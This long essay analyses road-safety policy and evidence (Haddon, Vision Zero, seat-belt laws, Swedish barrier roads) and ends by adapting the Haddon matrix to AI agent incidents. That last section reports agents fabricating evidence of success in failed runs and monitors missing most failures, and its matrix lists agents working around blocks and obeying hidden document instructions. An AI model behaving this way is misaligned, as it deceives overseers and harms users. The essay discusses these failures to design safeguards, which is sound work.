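Braking before a crash can make the impact speed much lower than the travel speed. Tingvall calculates that one second of braking at a deceleration equal to gravity slows a car by about 36 km/h. A car travelling at 66 km/h would then hit a pedestrian at 30 km/h, with about a fifth of its original energy. He considers that second of braking as valuable as everything seat belts and stronger car bodies had achieved, which is why automatic braking interested him so much.

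Under Vision Zero, speed limits depend on the road and the cars. If a two-way road has no barrier down the middle, the limit should be 70 km/h, and a government that wants people to drive at 100 has to pay for a barrier. Tingvall and Haworth describe this as making mobility "a function of safety", whereas older policies traded one against the other.

The thresholds are less exact than they appear in the table. Tingvall and Haworth treat injury as a dose-response relationship, in which more force means more risk. They give the pedestrian figure as approximate. A frail person may die in a collision that a healthy adult would survive. Tingvall concedes that it was hard to check whether the model would hold in reality.

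### More crashes, fewer deaths

In early 1995 Tingvall came across a researcher's comparison of roundabouts with ordinary junctions. Roundabouts cut a car occupant's risk of death by more than 90% but had little or no effect on crashes with only minor injuries. He calls this perhaps the biggest eye-opener of his career, because the gain had not come from preventing crashes.

Traffic lights work well until somebody runs a red light, and then one car can hit the side of another at full speed. A roundabout makes everyone slow down, and cars that collide usually meet at a shallower angle. Drivers may misjudge a gap more often, but those mistakes do less harm.

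The expected number of fatal crashes is the number of crashes multiplied by the chance that a crash kills someone. Suppose a junction with traffic lights has 100 crashes in ten years and 2% of them are fatal, which makes two fatal crashes. If a roundabout in the same place had 130 crashes, of which 0.1% were fatal, the expected number would be 0.13. An official who ranked the two designs by number of crashes would choose the traffic lights. Tingvall and Haworth therefore say that a safe junction may have more accidents than a less safe one. The Swedish Transport Administration (Trafikverket) still takes this view, and writes in *This is Vision Zero* that the main problem is death and lifelong injury, not accidents as such.

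Some critics object that minor injuries are very common and also cause suffering and expense. That is a fair reason to keep counting them, but a weak reason to give them the same priority as deaths. Counts of AI incidents can similarly mislead if a wrong answer and a deleted database each count as one incident.

Vision Zero is also known as "Safe System". In 1998 Tingvall moved to Australia, where the head of Victoria's road administration "immediately hated the whole idea of Vision Zero". Eric Howard, the administration's director of traffic safety, or someone on his staff, suggested the name "Safe System" instead. Tingvall treats the two as synonyms, but people now use Safe System for a wider family of policies that accept human error and design roads, vehicles and speeds so that errors do not kill. *The role of safety in modal choice and shift* lists Australia among the first countries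 to adopt it formally.

### The legal duty that mostly never came

Sweden's parliament had made system designers responsible in principle, and the government intended to work out what that meant in law. Belin and Tillgren, in *Vision Zero. How a Policy Innovation is Dashed by Interest Conflicts* (2012), traced the attempt through official documents from 1997 to 2009. They concluded that Sweden had "only minimally realized" a legal duty on designers.

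In 1998, after two men died in a crash, the head of a voluntary road safety organisation accused the Road Administration of causing a death. After a newspaper took up the criticism, the government announced an inquiry into who was responsible for safe roads and an evaluation of how the voluntary organisation was using its government funding.

The inquiry reported in 2000 that road traffic law hardly regulated designers' responsibility for preventing injuries, unlike the law on workplaces and other kinds of transport. It proposed a new law for all system designers, but the government never put it into effect. Later inquiries suggested starting with road authorities alone. Sweden then passed a Road Safety Act that requires state road authorities to take the measures necessary to prevent serious injuries, but only on the trans-European network, which makes up about a fifth of the country's road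 network and carries 62% of the traffic. Even this duty came from a European directive that Sweden had opposed while it was being prepared. The government declined to go further because the costs were uncertain and it wanted less regulation.

Belin and Tillgren think the breadth of the term "system designer" was part of the trouble, since it is hard to write a law that applies to almost everybody. But narrowing the law to road authorities created another difficulty. The authorities would bear the costs and were organised enough to resist, while the benefits would go to millions of road users who were not organised. Broad agreement was easier in 1997, before anyone had been asked to pay.

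Belin and Tillgren hesitate to call this a failure, because the government was also trying to influence designers in other ways. It spent more on safety measures for national roads and backed Euro NCAP, which crash-tests new cars and publishes star ratings. If such measures worked, there was less need for a law. But Belin and Tillgren did not test whether the measures worked, and Belin was hardly neutral, having spent much of his career in Swedish road safety administration. His background makes the paper's critical finding more convincing than its lenient interpretation.

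Tingvall originally thought a few ethical guidelines would be enough for designers, but he now suggests a "duty of care" law. He complains that an international convention requires drivers to be able to stop before any foreseeable obstruction, which he considers impossible, but has no comparable rules for road providers. He had also hoped customers would push taxi and haulage companies to drive safely, but many of their drivers still speed.

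He also thinks politicians should no longer set speed limits, since parliament does not set the maximum load for a bridge. Engineers can work out how much force a body will survive, but how much travel time a country should give up to keep crashes below that limit remains a political choice.

### Is zero a sensible goal?

Many people find zero unrealistic, and some argue that an impossible goal discourages the people meant to reach it. Tingvall and Haworth reply that zero describes the finished system, not a target for a particular date, so planners can use it to tell whether a new road brings them closer. Police forces don't plan for an acceptable number of murders either, and few people call that irrational. The lack of a date is a weakness, however, because nobody can be said to have missed the goal. Sweden has added targets with deadlines. Belin found those of 1996 and 1998 more or less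 unrealistic by historical standards, though he thinks difficult targets may still push people to do more.

Cost is a harder problem. In 1999 the road safety researcher Rune Elvik argued that eliminating one cause of death could use up money that would have saved more people elsewhere, and might therefore raise total mortality. His estimate relied on a very uncertain conversion of lost income into lost lives, but his point about limited budgets does not depend on it.

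Tingvall answers that new methods have made safety cheaper. By his figures, saving one life a year took an investment of three billion kronor in 1995 and 300 million five years later. This shows that economists can overestimate the price of safety, but not that the last few deaths will be cheap to prevent. Under one of the policy's ethical rules, life and health "can never be exchanged for other benefits within the society". Taken literally, this would require Sweden to stop most traffic immediately. Supporters treat their compromises as temporary and unsatisfactory, which keeps up the pressure to improve but gives a government no way to decide how to divide its money between roads and hospitals.

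Others object that Vision Zero restricts freedom. People accept risks when they ski or swim, so perhaps they should be allowed to when they drive. But most people use the roads because they have to get somewhere, and Nihlén Fahlquist points out that drivers also endanger others. She thinks the danger to others is probably the best defence of compulsory alcohol interlocks, which stop a car from starting until the driver passes a breath test.

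Her argument works less well for seat belts and motorcycle helmets, which mainly protect the person wearing them. Supporters can point to the cost of treating the injured, but the philosopher Gerald Dworkin noted that motorcyclists could cover that cost by buying insurance. Vision Zero cannot easily leave belts to personal choice, because its speed table is based on the assumption that everyone wears one. Nihlén Fahlquist also warns that cars connected to roadside equipment could allow extensive surveillance.

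Finally, some critics fear that people will drive carelessly if somebody else is responsible for their safety. The rules do not excuse careless driving, but drivers might feel that they do. How likely this is depends on the device. An alcohol interlock checks the driver once and then gives no help, so it offers little reason to relax. A system that monitors for collision risks throughout a journey might well make drivers less attentive, as automation has sometimes done to pilots. Designers who add such a system have to allow for the inattention it may cause.

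## What did road safety gain by looking beyond the driver?

In 1960, 28,183 people died in cars and light trucks on American roads. The number fell to 21,696 in 2012, although Americans drove four times as far. Kahane (2015) calculated in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, a report for NHTSA, that deaths per mile had fallen by 81%. Carmakers had fitted belts and airbags by then, but the country had also built the Interstate highways, cracked down on drunk driving and improved its emergency medicine. It also had fewer young drivers, who have high death rates.

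To find out how much of this came from looking beyond the driver, researchers have to estimate how many people would have died otherwise. Nobody can observe that number, so the answer depends a good deal on their method.

### Lives saved by safer cars

Kahane estimated in 2004 that vehicle safety technologies had saved 328,551 lives from 1960 to 2002. A later update added nine technologies and ten more years of crashes, and the estimate rose to 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012.

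Kahane started with NHTSA's record of every fatal crash in the country, which goes back to 1975. He identified the safety devices in each vehicle and estimated how many more people would have died without them. He took each device's effect from NHTSA's own evaluations, which first compared vehicles built just before a model received the device with vehicles built just after.

Kahane's example begins with 1,000 drivers who die in frontal collisions with other vehicles, in cars with 1960 equipment.

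| Equipment | Deaths prevented among those remaining | Deaths | Lives saved by the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid steering column, no belt, no airbag | – | 1,000 | – |
| Add a steering column that absorbs energy | 12.1% | 879 | 121 |
| Add a lap-and-shoulder belt, and wear it | 42% | 510 | 369 |
| Add a frontal airbag | 25.3% | 381 | 129 |

Each percentage applies only to the deaths that are left, so the three devices together prevent 62% of the deaths, and not the 79% that simple addition would give. Kahane then runs the calculation backwards. If *N* drivers died in cars with all three devices, the number who would have died without them is

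*N* / [(1 − *e*₁)(1 − *e*₂)(1 − *e*₃)]

where each *e* is the share of deaths that one device prevents. With 381 recorded deaths, the formula gives about 1,000, which means that some 619 other drivers had crashes that would once have killed them.

The order in which the devices are removed changes the credit each one gets, but not the total. An airbag counted first would get more credit than the same airbag counted last, because more deaths would be left for it to prevent. Dividing the credit for a rescue is therefore as arbitrary as dividing the blame for a crash. The method also assumes that people would have driven the same way and had the same crashes in more dangerous cars, which some economists dispute.

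By this count, vehicle technologies saved 27,621 lives in 2012. Belts accounted for 15,485 of them, frontal airbags for 2,930, and energy-absorbing steering assemblies for 2,407. These assemblies replaced the rigid shafts that Haddon had complained about. Belts also accounted for just over half of the earlier total, about 168,542 of the 328,551 lives, according to *More than 300,000 lives have been saved, thanks to vehicle safety technologies*.

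Only three items on Kahane's list for 2012 help to prevent crashes: better brakes, reflective tape on heavy trailers, and electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels when a car starts to skid. Together they saved about 2,000 people, or 7% of all the lives saved. Nearly all the others were saved by technology that protected them once a crash had begun. This strongly supports Haddon's claim that designers had neglected the second row of the matrix. It doesn't show that preventing crashes is a poor investment, because the study covers only vehicle technology, and only about a fifth of vehicles had stability control in 2012.

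The result gives less support to Haddon's preference for passive measures, because the device that saved by far the most lives is the seat belt, which people have to fasten themselves.

Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS*, extended the count to 2019 and estimated that more than 860,000 lives had been saved since 1968. They attributed 552,174 of these, or 64%, to the federal standards and the rest to voluntary adoption, since carmakers sometimes fitted a device before any rule required it. NHTSA credited its standards with all 860,000 in its announcement, *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*.

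NHTSA was evaluating its own work here, so some scepticism is reasonable, but the estimated benefits far exceed the costs. Simons and colleagues estimate that the technologies cost about $1.05 trillion in 2019 dollars, including the extra fuel needed to carry their weight. They estimate the benefits at $3.7 trillion in avoided medical bills, lost work, damage and similar losses, or $17.3 trillion if the value of life and health itself is included. Even the lower benefit estimate would have to be more than three times too high for the costs to exceed the benefits. However, the cost estimate leaves out the publicity campaigns that persuaded people to wear belts.

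### The other half of the fall

Safer vehicles explain only part of the 81% fall in deaths per mile. Kahane estimated that the average vehicle on the road in 2012 carried 44% of the risk of one from the 1950s, given the same driver, road and medical care. Deaths per mile had fallen to 19% of their 1960 level, so by this estimate everything else must have cut the risk to about 43% of what it was (0.44 × 0.43 ≈ 0.19), about the same reduction as vehicles made.

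The two indexes fell mainly at different times. The big fall in the "everything else" index came between 1965 and 1975, when the baby boomers began to grow out of the most dangerous age for drivers, many Interstates opened, and more women, who have lower death rates, began driving. An energy crisis and a national speed limit of 55 miles an hour came towards the end of that period. Most cars still had little safety equipment. From 1983 to 2012, the vehicle index fell from 87 to 44, while the "everything else" index fell only from 51 to 43.

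The second index is what remains after Kahane has removed the vehicles' contribution, so it mixes deliberate policy with luck. Some people survived because a road authority had put up a guard rail, and others because the country's drivers were getting older. Kahane warns that changes in population and the economy hide much of what safer roads, better ambulances and drink-driving programmes achieved after 1983. Studying particular roads is a better way to see what a road measure does.

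### A cable down the middle

In the 1990s, much of Sweden's main road network consisted of wide two-lane roads with only paint separating opposing traffic. A driver who drifted across the line could hit another car head-on at the combined speed of both. Sweden responded with the 2+1 road, which has three lanes and a wire-rope barrier between opposing traffic. The middle lane alternates between directions so that everyone gets a chance to overtake. The new layout usually fits on the existing road, and by 2020 Sweden had converted several thousand kilometres, according to *The Swedish 2+1 with wire rope median* by iRAP, a charity that assesses roads for safety.

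Vadeby and Björketun (2016), in *Säker framkomlighet*, a study for the Swedish Transport Administration, evaluated a narrower version that fits on roads about nine metres wide. They compared the number of people killed or seriously injured before and after the conversion and made two corrections, the first for the general trend. Deaths and serious injuries on rural state roads had fallen by 29% over the same period, so a road with 100 victims before would have been expected to have about 71 afterwards without any barrier, and only a fall below 71 counts as evidence for the barrier.

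The second correction was for regression to the mean. Roads that officials pick because of a recent run of bad years will probably improve anyway, as the bad luck ends. Vadeby and Björketun adjusted for this using what was normal for each type of road, and the adjustment made little difference to the result for the barriers.

The narrow 2+1 roads had 62% fewer people killed or seriously injured than expected, which would mean about 27 victims instead of 71. Away from junctions, the reduction was 71%. Injury crashes fell by only 29%, which was not statistically significant, so the barriers seem to have made crashes much milder as well as somewhat rarer. Deaths and serious injuries fell even though the authorities had raised the speed limit from 90 to 100 km/h on almost all of these stretches.

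Vadeby and Björketun also studied rumble strips, grooves in the road that make a noise when a tyre crosses them. This allows a rough comparison between warning drivers and restraining their cars.

| Measure | Fall in people killed or seriously injured, after both corrections |
|---|---|
| Narrow 2+1 road with a barrier | About 62% |
| 2+1 road with paint and rumble strips in place of a barrier | 44%, away from junctions |
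| Rumble strips along the centre of a two-lane road | 15%, away from junctions |
| Rumble strips on the shoulder of a motorway | 12% |

A rumble strip works only if the driver hears it and steers back in time, while a barrier works even if the driver is asleep. The roads differed, so the comparison was not controlled. The figure for painted roads is especially uncertain, because without the correction for regression to the mean it drops to 29% and is no longer significant. Still, the order is what we would expect from Haddon's distinction between active and passive measures.

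The size of the barrier's effect is also uncertain. The period after conversion was short, and the police reported injuries poorly in 2014, though that should have affected the other roads too. iRAP quotes a conference paper by Vadeby from the same year that puts the fall at 50%. It also reproduces a 2009 evaluation by Carlsson, which found a 63% reduction on ordinary 2+1 roads with a limit of 90 km/h, but only 39% where the limit was 110. Higher speeds seem to reduce the benefit. Even the lowest of these figures is large for a single change to a road, and achieving it did not require Swedes to become better drivers.

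### A whole package in the Netherlands

The Netherlands started its own Safe System programme, called Sustainable Safety, in 1998. Road authorities separated roads meant for through traffic from streets that only give access to houses and farms. They turned many of these access streets into 30 km/h zones in towns and 60 km/h zones in the country. Weijermars, Aarts and colleagues (2022) explain in *Sustainable Safety in the Netherlands* that humps, brick paving and short straight sections keep speeds down on quiet streets, so the police can concentrate on busy roads.

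*Ten years of Sustainable Safety in the Netherlands* estimates that the measures prevented 1,600 to 1,700 deaths between 1998 and 2007. In 2007 alone they prevented 300 to 400, about a third of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred. Deaths per billion kilometres fell from 7.3 to 4.7, and the benefits were 3.6 times the costs.

Risk on Dutch roads was already falling before 1998, so a further fall at the same rate would not prove much. But the fall sped up. SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, reports that the average yearly reduction in risk went from 2.6% to 5.8%, and the programme is an obvious possible cause.

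But the estimate covers everything that happened under the programme's name, including regional police teams for traffic enforcement and cars that protected their occupants better. Dutch people would have bought safer cars without Sustainable Safety, because carmakers sell the same models across Europe. Weijermars and colleagues note that some of the road measures predated the programme, including an extensive network of cycle paths and 30 km/h zones. SWOV also invented the approach it was evaluating. The Dutch figures are good evidence that a broad package worked, but they don't show how much of the benefit came from the roads, the police or the cars.

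### Did Vision Zero speed things up?

One way to judge Vision Zero is by the number of road deaths in Sweden. Parliament adopted the policy in 1997, when the official count was 541. The count dipped to 531 in 1998, rose to 591 by 2000 and then began to fall. Trafikanalys' *Vägtrafikskador 2009* (2010), the official statistics, gives 358 for 2009, and from 2019 to 2024 there were between 200 and 230 deaths a year.

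That is a large fall, but Sweden had been reducing its road deaths for decades. Whether Vision Zero made the decline faster depends on which year the comparison starts from.

| Period | Deaths per year, start and end | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 to 1997 | 1,307 to 541 | 3.2% |
| 1990 to 1997 | 772 to 541 | 5.0% |
| 1997 to 2019 | 541 to 221 | 4.0% |

Progress after 1997 looks faster than before if the comparison starts in 1970, but slower if it starts in 1990. Neither starting point is obviously right. Sweden had a deep recession in the early 1990s, and people drive less in recessions. Since 2010 the official count has left out suicides, which makes the later figures look slightly better. On the other hand, a country that has already prevented the deaths that are easiest to prevent may do well just to keep up the same pace.

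Between 1997 and 2019, road deaths fell by about 59% in both Sweden and Denmark, by 64% in Norway and by about half in Britain. Norway adopted Vision Zero soon after Sweden, but Britain used ordinary casualty targets for most of the period and still did nearly as well. In the United States, deaths fell by only about 13%. Sweden was therefore one of several countries that improved a great deal, and its total decline doesn't stand out among them.

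Researchers have studied Norway more closely. *Explaining the decline in fatal and serious injuries in Norway 2000-2019* (Elvik and Høye, 2022) fits a trend line that shows deaths falling by 68.6% and serious injuries by 50.5%. An earlier report on the same decline, *Explaining the decline in traffic fatalities and serious injuries in Norway* (Elvik and Høye, 2021), names lower speeds, safety treatments on roads and safer cars as the three most important factors. More people also wore seat belts. These changes are close to what Tingvall would have recommended, though a country could make all of them without adopting a philosophy of road safety.

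Elvik and Nævestad (2023), in *Does empirical evidence support the effectiveness of the Safe System approach*, tried to test the philosophy as a whole. They defined simple measures of the main elements of a Safe System and compared them with changes in deaths and serious injuries in Norway. The pattern broadly matched what the theory predicts. They conclude that the approach very probably made the improvement larger, but they state that their models do not support a causal interpretation. Such an interpretation would be hard to support with data from one country where many things were improving at once.

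That uncertainty is common in the field. *Evidence-based and data-driven road safety management* (2015) says that researchers understand fairly well why rich countries' roads became safer but lack "conclusive evidence".

### Laws that changed drivers

The sharpest improvement in Kahane's record came when more drivers and passengers wore seat belts. The number of lives saved each year by vehicle technologies rose from 4,835 in 1984 to about 11,300 in 1988, mainly because states began to pass laws requiring people to wear the belts that had been in cars for years. According to Simons and colleagues, fewer than 15% of people wore them in 1983, and more than 80% did by 2007. NHTSA's *Traffic Crashes Cost America $340 Billion in 2019* estimates that seat belt use saved 404,000 people between 1975 and 2019.

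The belt and the law both deserve credit for saving these people, because the law depended on cars having belts and most of the belts would have gone unused without the law. Kahane includes belt use in the vehicle index, so he counts a large success in changing behaviour as a success for vehicles.

Drink-driving laws have also worked. By Kahane's figures, the share of American road deaths that involved an alcohol-impaired driver fell from more than 40% in 1984 to 31% in 2012, though 14,219 people still died in alcohol-involved crashes in 2019. Speed cameras have a good record too. A 2010 Cochrane review by Cecilia Wilson and colleagues collected 35 studies, and those that looked at serious crashes near cameras found reductions of 11% to 44%. Many of the studies were of only moderate quality, but their results agreed in direction. Even Tingvall and Haworth, in the paper that sets out Vision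 Zero's rules, credit such measures in the Australian state of Victoria, where road deaths roughly halved between 1989 and 1992 as the police expanded breath tests and speed cameras.

Leonard Evans, a physicist who had worked on safety at General Motors, used such results to make a wider argument. In *Traffic Safety* (2004) he argued that the United States had concentrated on vehicles and neglected how people drive, and that many thousands of people had died as a result. Between 1979 and 2002, road deaths fell by 16% in the United States, 46% in Britain, 50% in Canada and 51% in Australia. All four countries had access to much the same vehicle technology, so Evans looked to their policies towards drivers to explain the difference. The other three had been quicker to require seat belts and stricter about speed and alcohol.

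Evans once worked for a carmaker and might be expected to make this argument, but the numbers still need explaining. Part of the gap has other causes. Americans drove many more miles over the period, and a comparison of total deaths doesn't adjust for that. Still, Kahane's figures fit Evans's complaint rather well. If the index for everything except vehicles barely moved after 1983, then most of the progress in the United States came from better cars, while other countries seem to have made progress in other ways too.

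Evans's evidence counts against relying on safer vehicles alone. It is much weaker evidence against treating traffic as a system, because the countries he admired got their results through random breath tests, cameras and belt laws, not by asking drivers to be careful. These measures change the rules and the chance of being caught for every driver at once. Under Vision Zero, the police and legislators who set them up are system designers.

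But if this answer credits every success to the system, no evidence could count against looking at the system. Truman's 1946 conference also asked for stricter policing and uniform laws, so the older approach never relied only on appeals to conscience. A more useful comparison is between measures that rely on each driver's goodwill and measures that change what drivers face. The belt campaign on cable television and the day without accidents relied on goodwill, while a breath-test checkpoint changes what drivers face, even though its whole purpose is to change how people behave.

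### Do safer cars invite riskier driving?

The most radical criticism came from the economist Sam Peltzman. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), he argued that drivers weigh the benefits of driving fast against the risk of getting hurt, so they take more risks when their cars protect them better. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20% higher without the new safety devices. Peltzman concluded that changes in driving, together with safety features that people would have bought anyway, had cancelled out almost all of this benefit. Some of his data suggested that fewer car occupants and more pedestrians were dying.

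If he was right, Kahane's figure of hundreds of thousands of lives saved is far too high. Kahane's model estimates how many more people would have died in less safe cars, assuming they would have crashed just as often. If they would have driven more carefully, many of those extra deaths would not have happened.

The argument can be checked with rough arithmetic. If a device makes a crash 20% less deadly, drivers have to crash 25% more often to cancel the gain, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. By 2012 vehicle technologies had cut the risk of death by 56%, so the danger from everything else would have had to more than double to cancel that gain. Such an increase should show up in Kahane's other index, but that index fell by more than half. Better roads and medicine could have offset some riskier driving, but hardly enough to cancel the benefit of safer cars.

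Belt laws allowed a more direct test. In a 2003 study, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared American states that introduced these laws at different times. If belts make people drive recklessly, pedestrians and cyclists, whom a driver's belt doesn't protect, should die more often after a law takes effect. Cohen and Einav found no significant sign of this. They also found that belt use reduced deaths overall, but by considerably less than NHTSA had assumed at the time. Peltzman's strong claim therefore looks wrong for belts, but the official estimates may still be too high.

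Some safety devices have helped less than hoped. The Regulatory Review reports that NHTSA found antilock brakes prevented crashes and injuries but not deaths. One possible reason is that drivers trusted their brakes and went faster. Another is that drivers could now steer while braking hard, and some steered off the road. It seems plausible that people adjust more to devices they can feel. A driver notices better brakes every day, but has no reason to think about a collapsible steering column before a crash.

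Governments can also give up some of a safety gain to allow faster travel. Sweden did so openly when it raised the limit on its new 2+1 roads, and deaths and serious injuries still fell. The value of any protective measure depends on how much of its benefit remains after everyone has adjusted to it, and for barriers and seat belts, most of it seems to remain.

### Vision Zero in American cities

Dozens of American cities adopted Vision Zero from 2014 onward, and traffic deaths later rose in several of them. Los Angeles adopted the policy in 2015 and aimed to end traffic deaths by 2025, but deaths rose from 186 in 2015 to about 300 in 2024. San Francisco promised to reach zero by 2024. It had 31 deaths in 2014 and more than 40 in 2024.

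Official reviews in 2025 offered explanations for both cities' results. Auditors in Los Angeles found weak political support, poor coordination between departments and many unfinished actions. San Francisco's civil grand jury, a panel of residents that reviews the city's government, criticised the police for having almost stopped issuing traffic tickets. Both cities had adopted the Vision Zero goal but done only part of the work, so their results don't show that the full programme fails.

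Road deaths across the United States rose by about a fifth between 2014 and 2024, so a city whose total stayed flat did better than average. New York adopted Vision Zero in 2014 and lowered its default speed limit to 25 miles an hour. Its road deaths fell from 299 in 2013 to about 250 in 2024. Cities also don't control everything that affects road deaths, since they cannot decide how heavy pickup trucks may be, and some need their state's permission to install cameras.

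These are fair points, but defenders of Vision Zero should use them carefully. If they credit the policy when deaths fall and blame poor execution when deaths rise, they make it impossible to test. The results in American cities at least show that adopting the goal is not enough to bring deaths down. This is consistent with Sweden's experience, where more people died on the roads in 2000 than in the year parliament voted for the policy, and the lasting fall came later, as the country rebuilt its roads and people bought better cars.

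### Searching, building and assigning responsibility

People who praise road safety for looking beyond the driver often combine three claims: experts began to search more widely for ways to prevent harm, particular engineering measures saved lives, and society made designers responsible. The evidence for these claims varies greatly.

The evidence is strongest for the engineering. NHTSA could compare similar cars with and without a device, and Vadeby and Björketun could compare the same road before and after the barrier went up. The estimates vary, and many came from people who worked for the agencies concerned. But an estimated effect as large as 62% on a stretch of road could be much too high and there would still be an effect.

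The benefit of a wider search is harder to measure, because no country tried to improve its roads both with and without one. None of these studies compares officials who used Haddon's matrix with officials who did not. The case for a wider search rests on the safety measures it led to. In 1946, Truman's conference had no plan for the design of cars. By 2012, car design and belts were saving more than 27,000 Americans a year, mostly in crashes that no one had managed to prevent, and those gains required someone to look at the inside of the car first. A wide search should also include the driver's behaviour, as Evans would insist, and belt laws, which target that behaviour, turned out to be one of the best measures it could find.

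The evidence for the new allocation of responsibility is mixed and depends on the kind of responsibility. Sweden made system designers ultimately responsible in principle but gave them hardly any legal responsibility. The Dutch programme did well without holding road authorities to account for crashes on badly designed roads, which Weijermars and colleagues still list as a possible next step. The American cities publicly accepted responsibility but had poor results. It is therefore hard to credit a general declaration of responsibility with saving many lives, although it may have helped officials get money for barriers and roundabouts.

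Specific duties have a better record. After 1966, American carmakers had to meet federal standards for particular parts of a car. Simons and colleagues attribute 552,174 saved lives to those requirements, beyond what carmakers did voluntarily. That figure relies on a guess about what carmakers would have done without the rules, so it could be well off. But carmakers had spent years resisting automatic crash protection, which suggests they would not have acted quickly on their own. Seat belt laws also impose a specific duty, but on the person in the seat.

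Training an AI model is like changing how a driver behaves, and nothing in the record of road safety suggests that this is wasted effort. Measures that changed how people drove saved many lives, most reliably when they did not depend on anyone's good intentions.

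## How can the matrix be redrawn for AI incidents?

Haddon developed his matrix for car crashes, but it can also be used for other kinds of harm. *A Systematic Analytic Approach to Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Planning* applies it to influenza and reports that Haddon himself used it to describe a polio outbreak. *Using the Haddon matrix to explore medical response strategies* applies it to terrorist bombings on the subway.

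Nobody appears to have published a Haddon matrix for AI incidents. The closest work, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026), sorts types of incident, such as deepfake fraud, into six phases that run from "no evidenced occurrence" to "rare and mitigated". These phases follow the spread of a type of harm through society, while Haddon's follow a single harmful event. The matrix below applies Haddon's method to AI incidents, and it is useful only if it identifies measures that people would otherwise miss.

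### Who is the driver?

In a crash, the human column of the matrix mostly concerns the driver, who steers the car and may also get hurt. AI products divide these roles in different ways. A chatbot's user resembles the driver, because the user chooses what to ask and whether to act on the answer, and the model resembles the vehicle. When an AI agent runs commands, the model is the driver, because it picks the actions and can make a driver's mistakes, such as relying on something it hasn't checked. The user is more like a passenger who has named the destination. The people harmed may be neither driver nor passenger, like the students whose work disappeared from DataTalks.Club.

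The simplest solution is to name the columns after things instead of roles: the model, the user and the environment. The user column can also include other people harmed. The environment splits into a technical part (scaffold, tools, permissions and data) and an organisational part (staff, rules and incentives), which makes twelve cells, as in many versions of the matrix used for road safety.

The lessons of road safety then apply to different columns for different products. The doubts about relying on careful drivers apply to the user of a chatbot, but to the model's judgment in an AI agent. A system prompt that asks the agent to be careful with live data resembles Truman's appeal to motorists. Asking the user to confirm every action is also an active measure, and Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, warn that people get used to such requests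 and grow tired of them. Withholding a password works even if neither the user nor the model is careful.

### When does the event begin?

For an AI agent, the event could start when the model goes wrong, when it damages something, or when somebody notices, and these moments can be far apart.

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,184 failed runs in which AI agents tried to complete programming tasks by typing commands. The runs combined seven models from 2025 with three scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted notes on each run, and two people checked the notes and marked when things went wrong, counting in steps of one piece of reasoning and one action each.

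By step 7, half of the runs had made the error that decided their outcome. The median point after which a run never recovered was about step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble typically came at about step 16, roughly ten steps after the error. In one run, the AI agent tried to enter a project folder at step 2, but the command failed silently. The agent then built an entire website in the wrong place, and no error message appeared until step 23.

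The median time between the decisive error and the point of no recovery was one step. The gap between the medians, steps 7 and 12, makes recovery look easier than it was, because the difference between two medians is not necessarily the median difference. About 39% of the errors left no time to recover, while 239 runs remained recoverable for more than ten steps.

Zhao and colleagues also asked a second model to read the opening steps of runs and detect failures as they happened. Even when it was given the task's requirements, it recognised only 29% of the cases in which a run had already passed the point of no recovery. It flagged fewer than 9% of failures before that point. The AI agents' own reports were also unreliable, since the agents fabricated evidence of success in 26% of the failed runs.

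The step counts will not carry over directly, because these runs failed tests without harming anyone and newer models are much more capable. The "point of no recovery" means only that no recovery followed. But the study gives good reasons not to start the event at the decisive error or at the first visible sign. People can often identify the decisive error only afterwards, and the damage may be complete by the time the first sign appears.

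A more practical rule is that the event begins with the first damaging action and ends when the damage stops growing. In Grigorev's case, unpacking the old state file belongs to the pre-event phase, the event lasted from the start of the `destroy` command to its last deletion, and recovering the data from AWS belongs to the post-event phase. An event like this may be over before anyone can react, so the measures in the middle row have to be in place beforehand. A leak of private data may have no clear end, because whoever receives the data can keep passing it on.

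### The matrix

Each cell lists some factors that can contribute to harm, followed by one possible countermeasure. As in Haddon's version, a countermeasure belongs to the phase in which it takes effect.

| Phase | Model | User and others affected | Technical environment | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-event | Acts on unchecked assumptions; forgets requirements; obeys instructions hidden in a document. Measure: train it to inspect a target before changing it | Gives a vague task; trusts answers too readily. Measure: teach users to state what is off limits | Needless credentials; test and live systems mixed together. Measure: issue credentials for one task at a time | Pressure to launch; nobody in charge of permissions. Measure: make a named person approve access to live systems |
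| Event | Ignores error messages; works around a block; keeps agreeing with a user in crisis. Measure: train it to stop when results contradict its assumptions | Is absent; cannot follow the commands. Measure: teach users how to halt a run | No spending cap; deletions take effect at once. Measure: add deletion protection that the AI agent cannot turn off | Nobody on call; staff unsure whether they may intervene. Measure: authorise staff on duty to stop any AI agent |
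| Post-event | Claims false success; makes things worse with a bad repair. Measure: train it to report failures and list its changes | Doesn't notice the harm; doesn't know whom to tell. Measure: show people how to report harm and get help | Backups lost with the original; missing logs. Measure: keep backups under a separate account | No recovery plan; staff hide mistakes for fear of blame. Measure: rehearse restoring the system |

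The study of coding runs supports several entries in the model column. Zhao and colleagues attributed 58% of decisive errors to information that the AI agent had but ignored, forgot or misread. This includes the 31% of decisive errors that came from false assumptions about the task or its surroundings. Another 33% came from a lack of knowledge or ability, and 9% from outside obstacles. The agent also made errors in successful runs, and recovered from at least one in 71% of them. It responded to a warning sign in 92% of successful runs and 37% of failed ones, counting only responses in failed runs that came before recovery became impossible.

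The 9% of failures attributed to the environment understates its role, because the annotators assigned only one cause to each run, like the NHTSA coders who assigned 94% of crashes to drivers. Changing only the scaffold raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate from 19% to 40% and GPT-5's from 34% to 45%. Since a better scaffold can prevent an error that a coder would attribute to the model, an analyst should fill in every column before deciding where to act.

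### Authority in place of energy

In a crash, the injury agent is mechanical energy. For AI agents, the best counterpart is the authority to act, which includes credentials, spending limits and access to irreversible commands. A model that can only produce text cannot delete a database, even if its judgment is poor.

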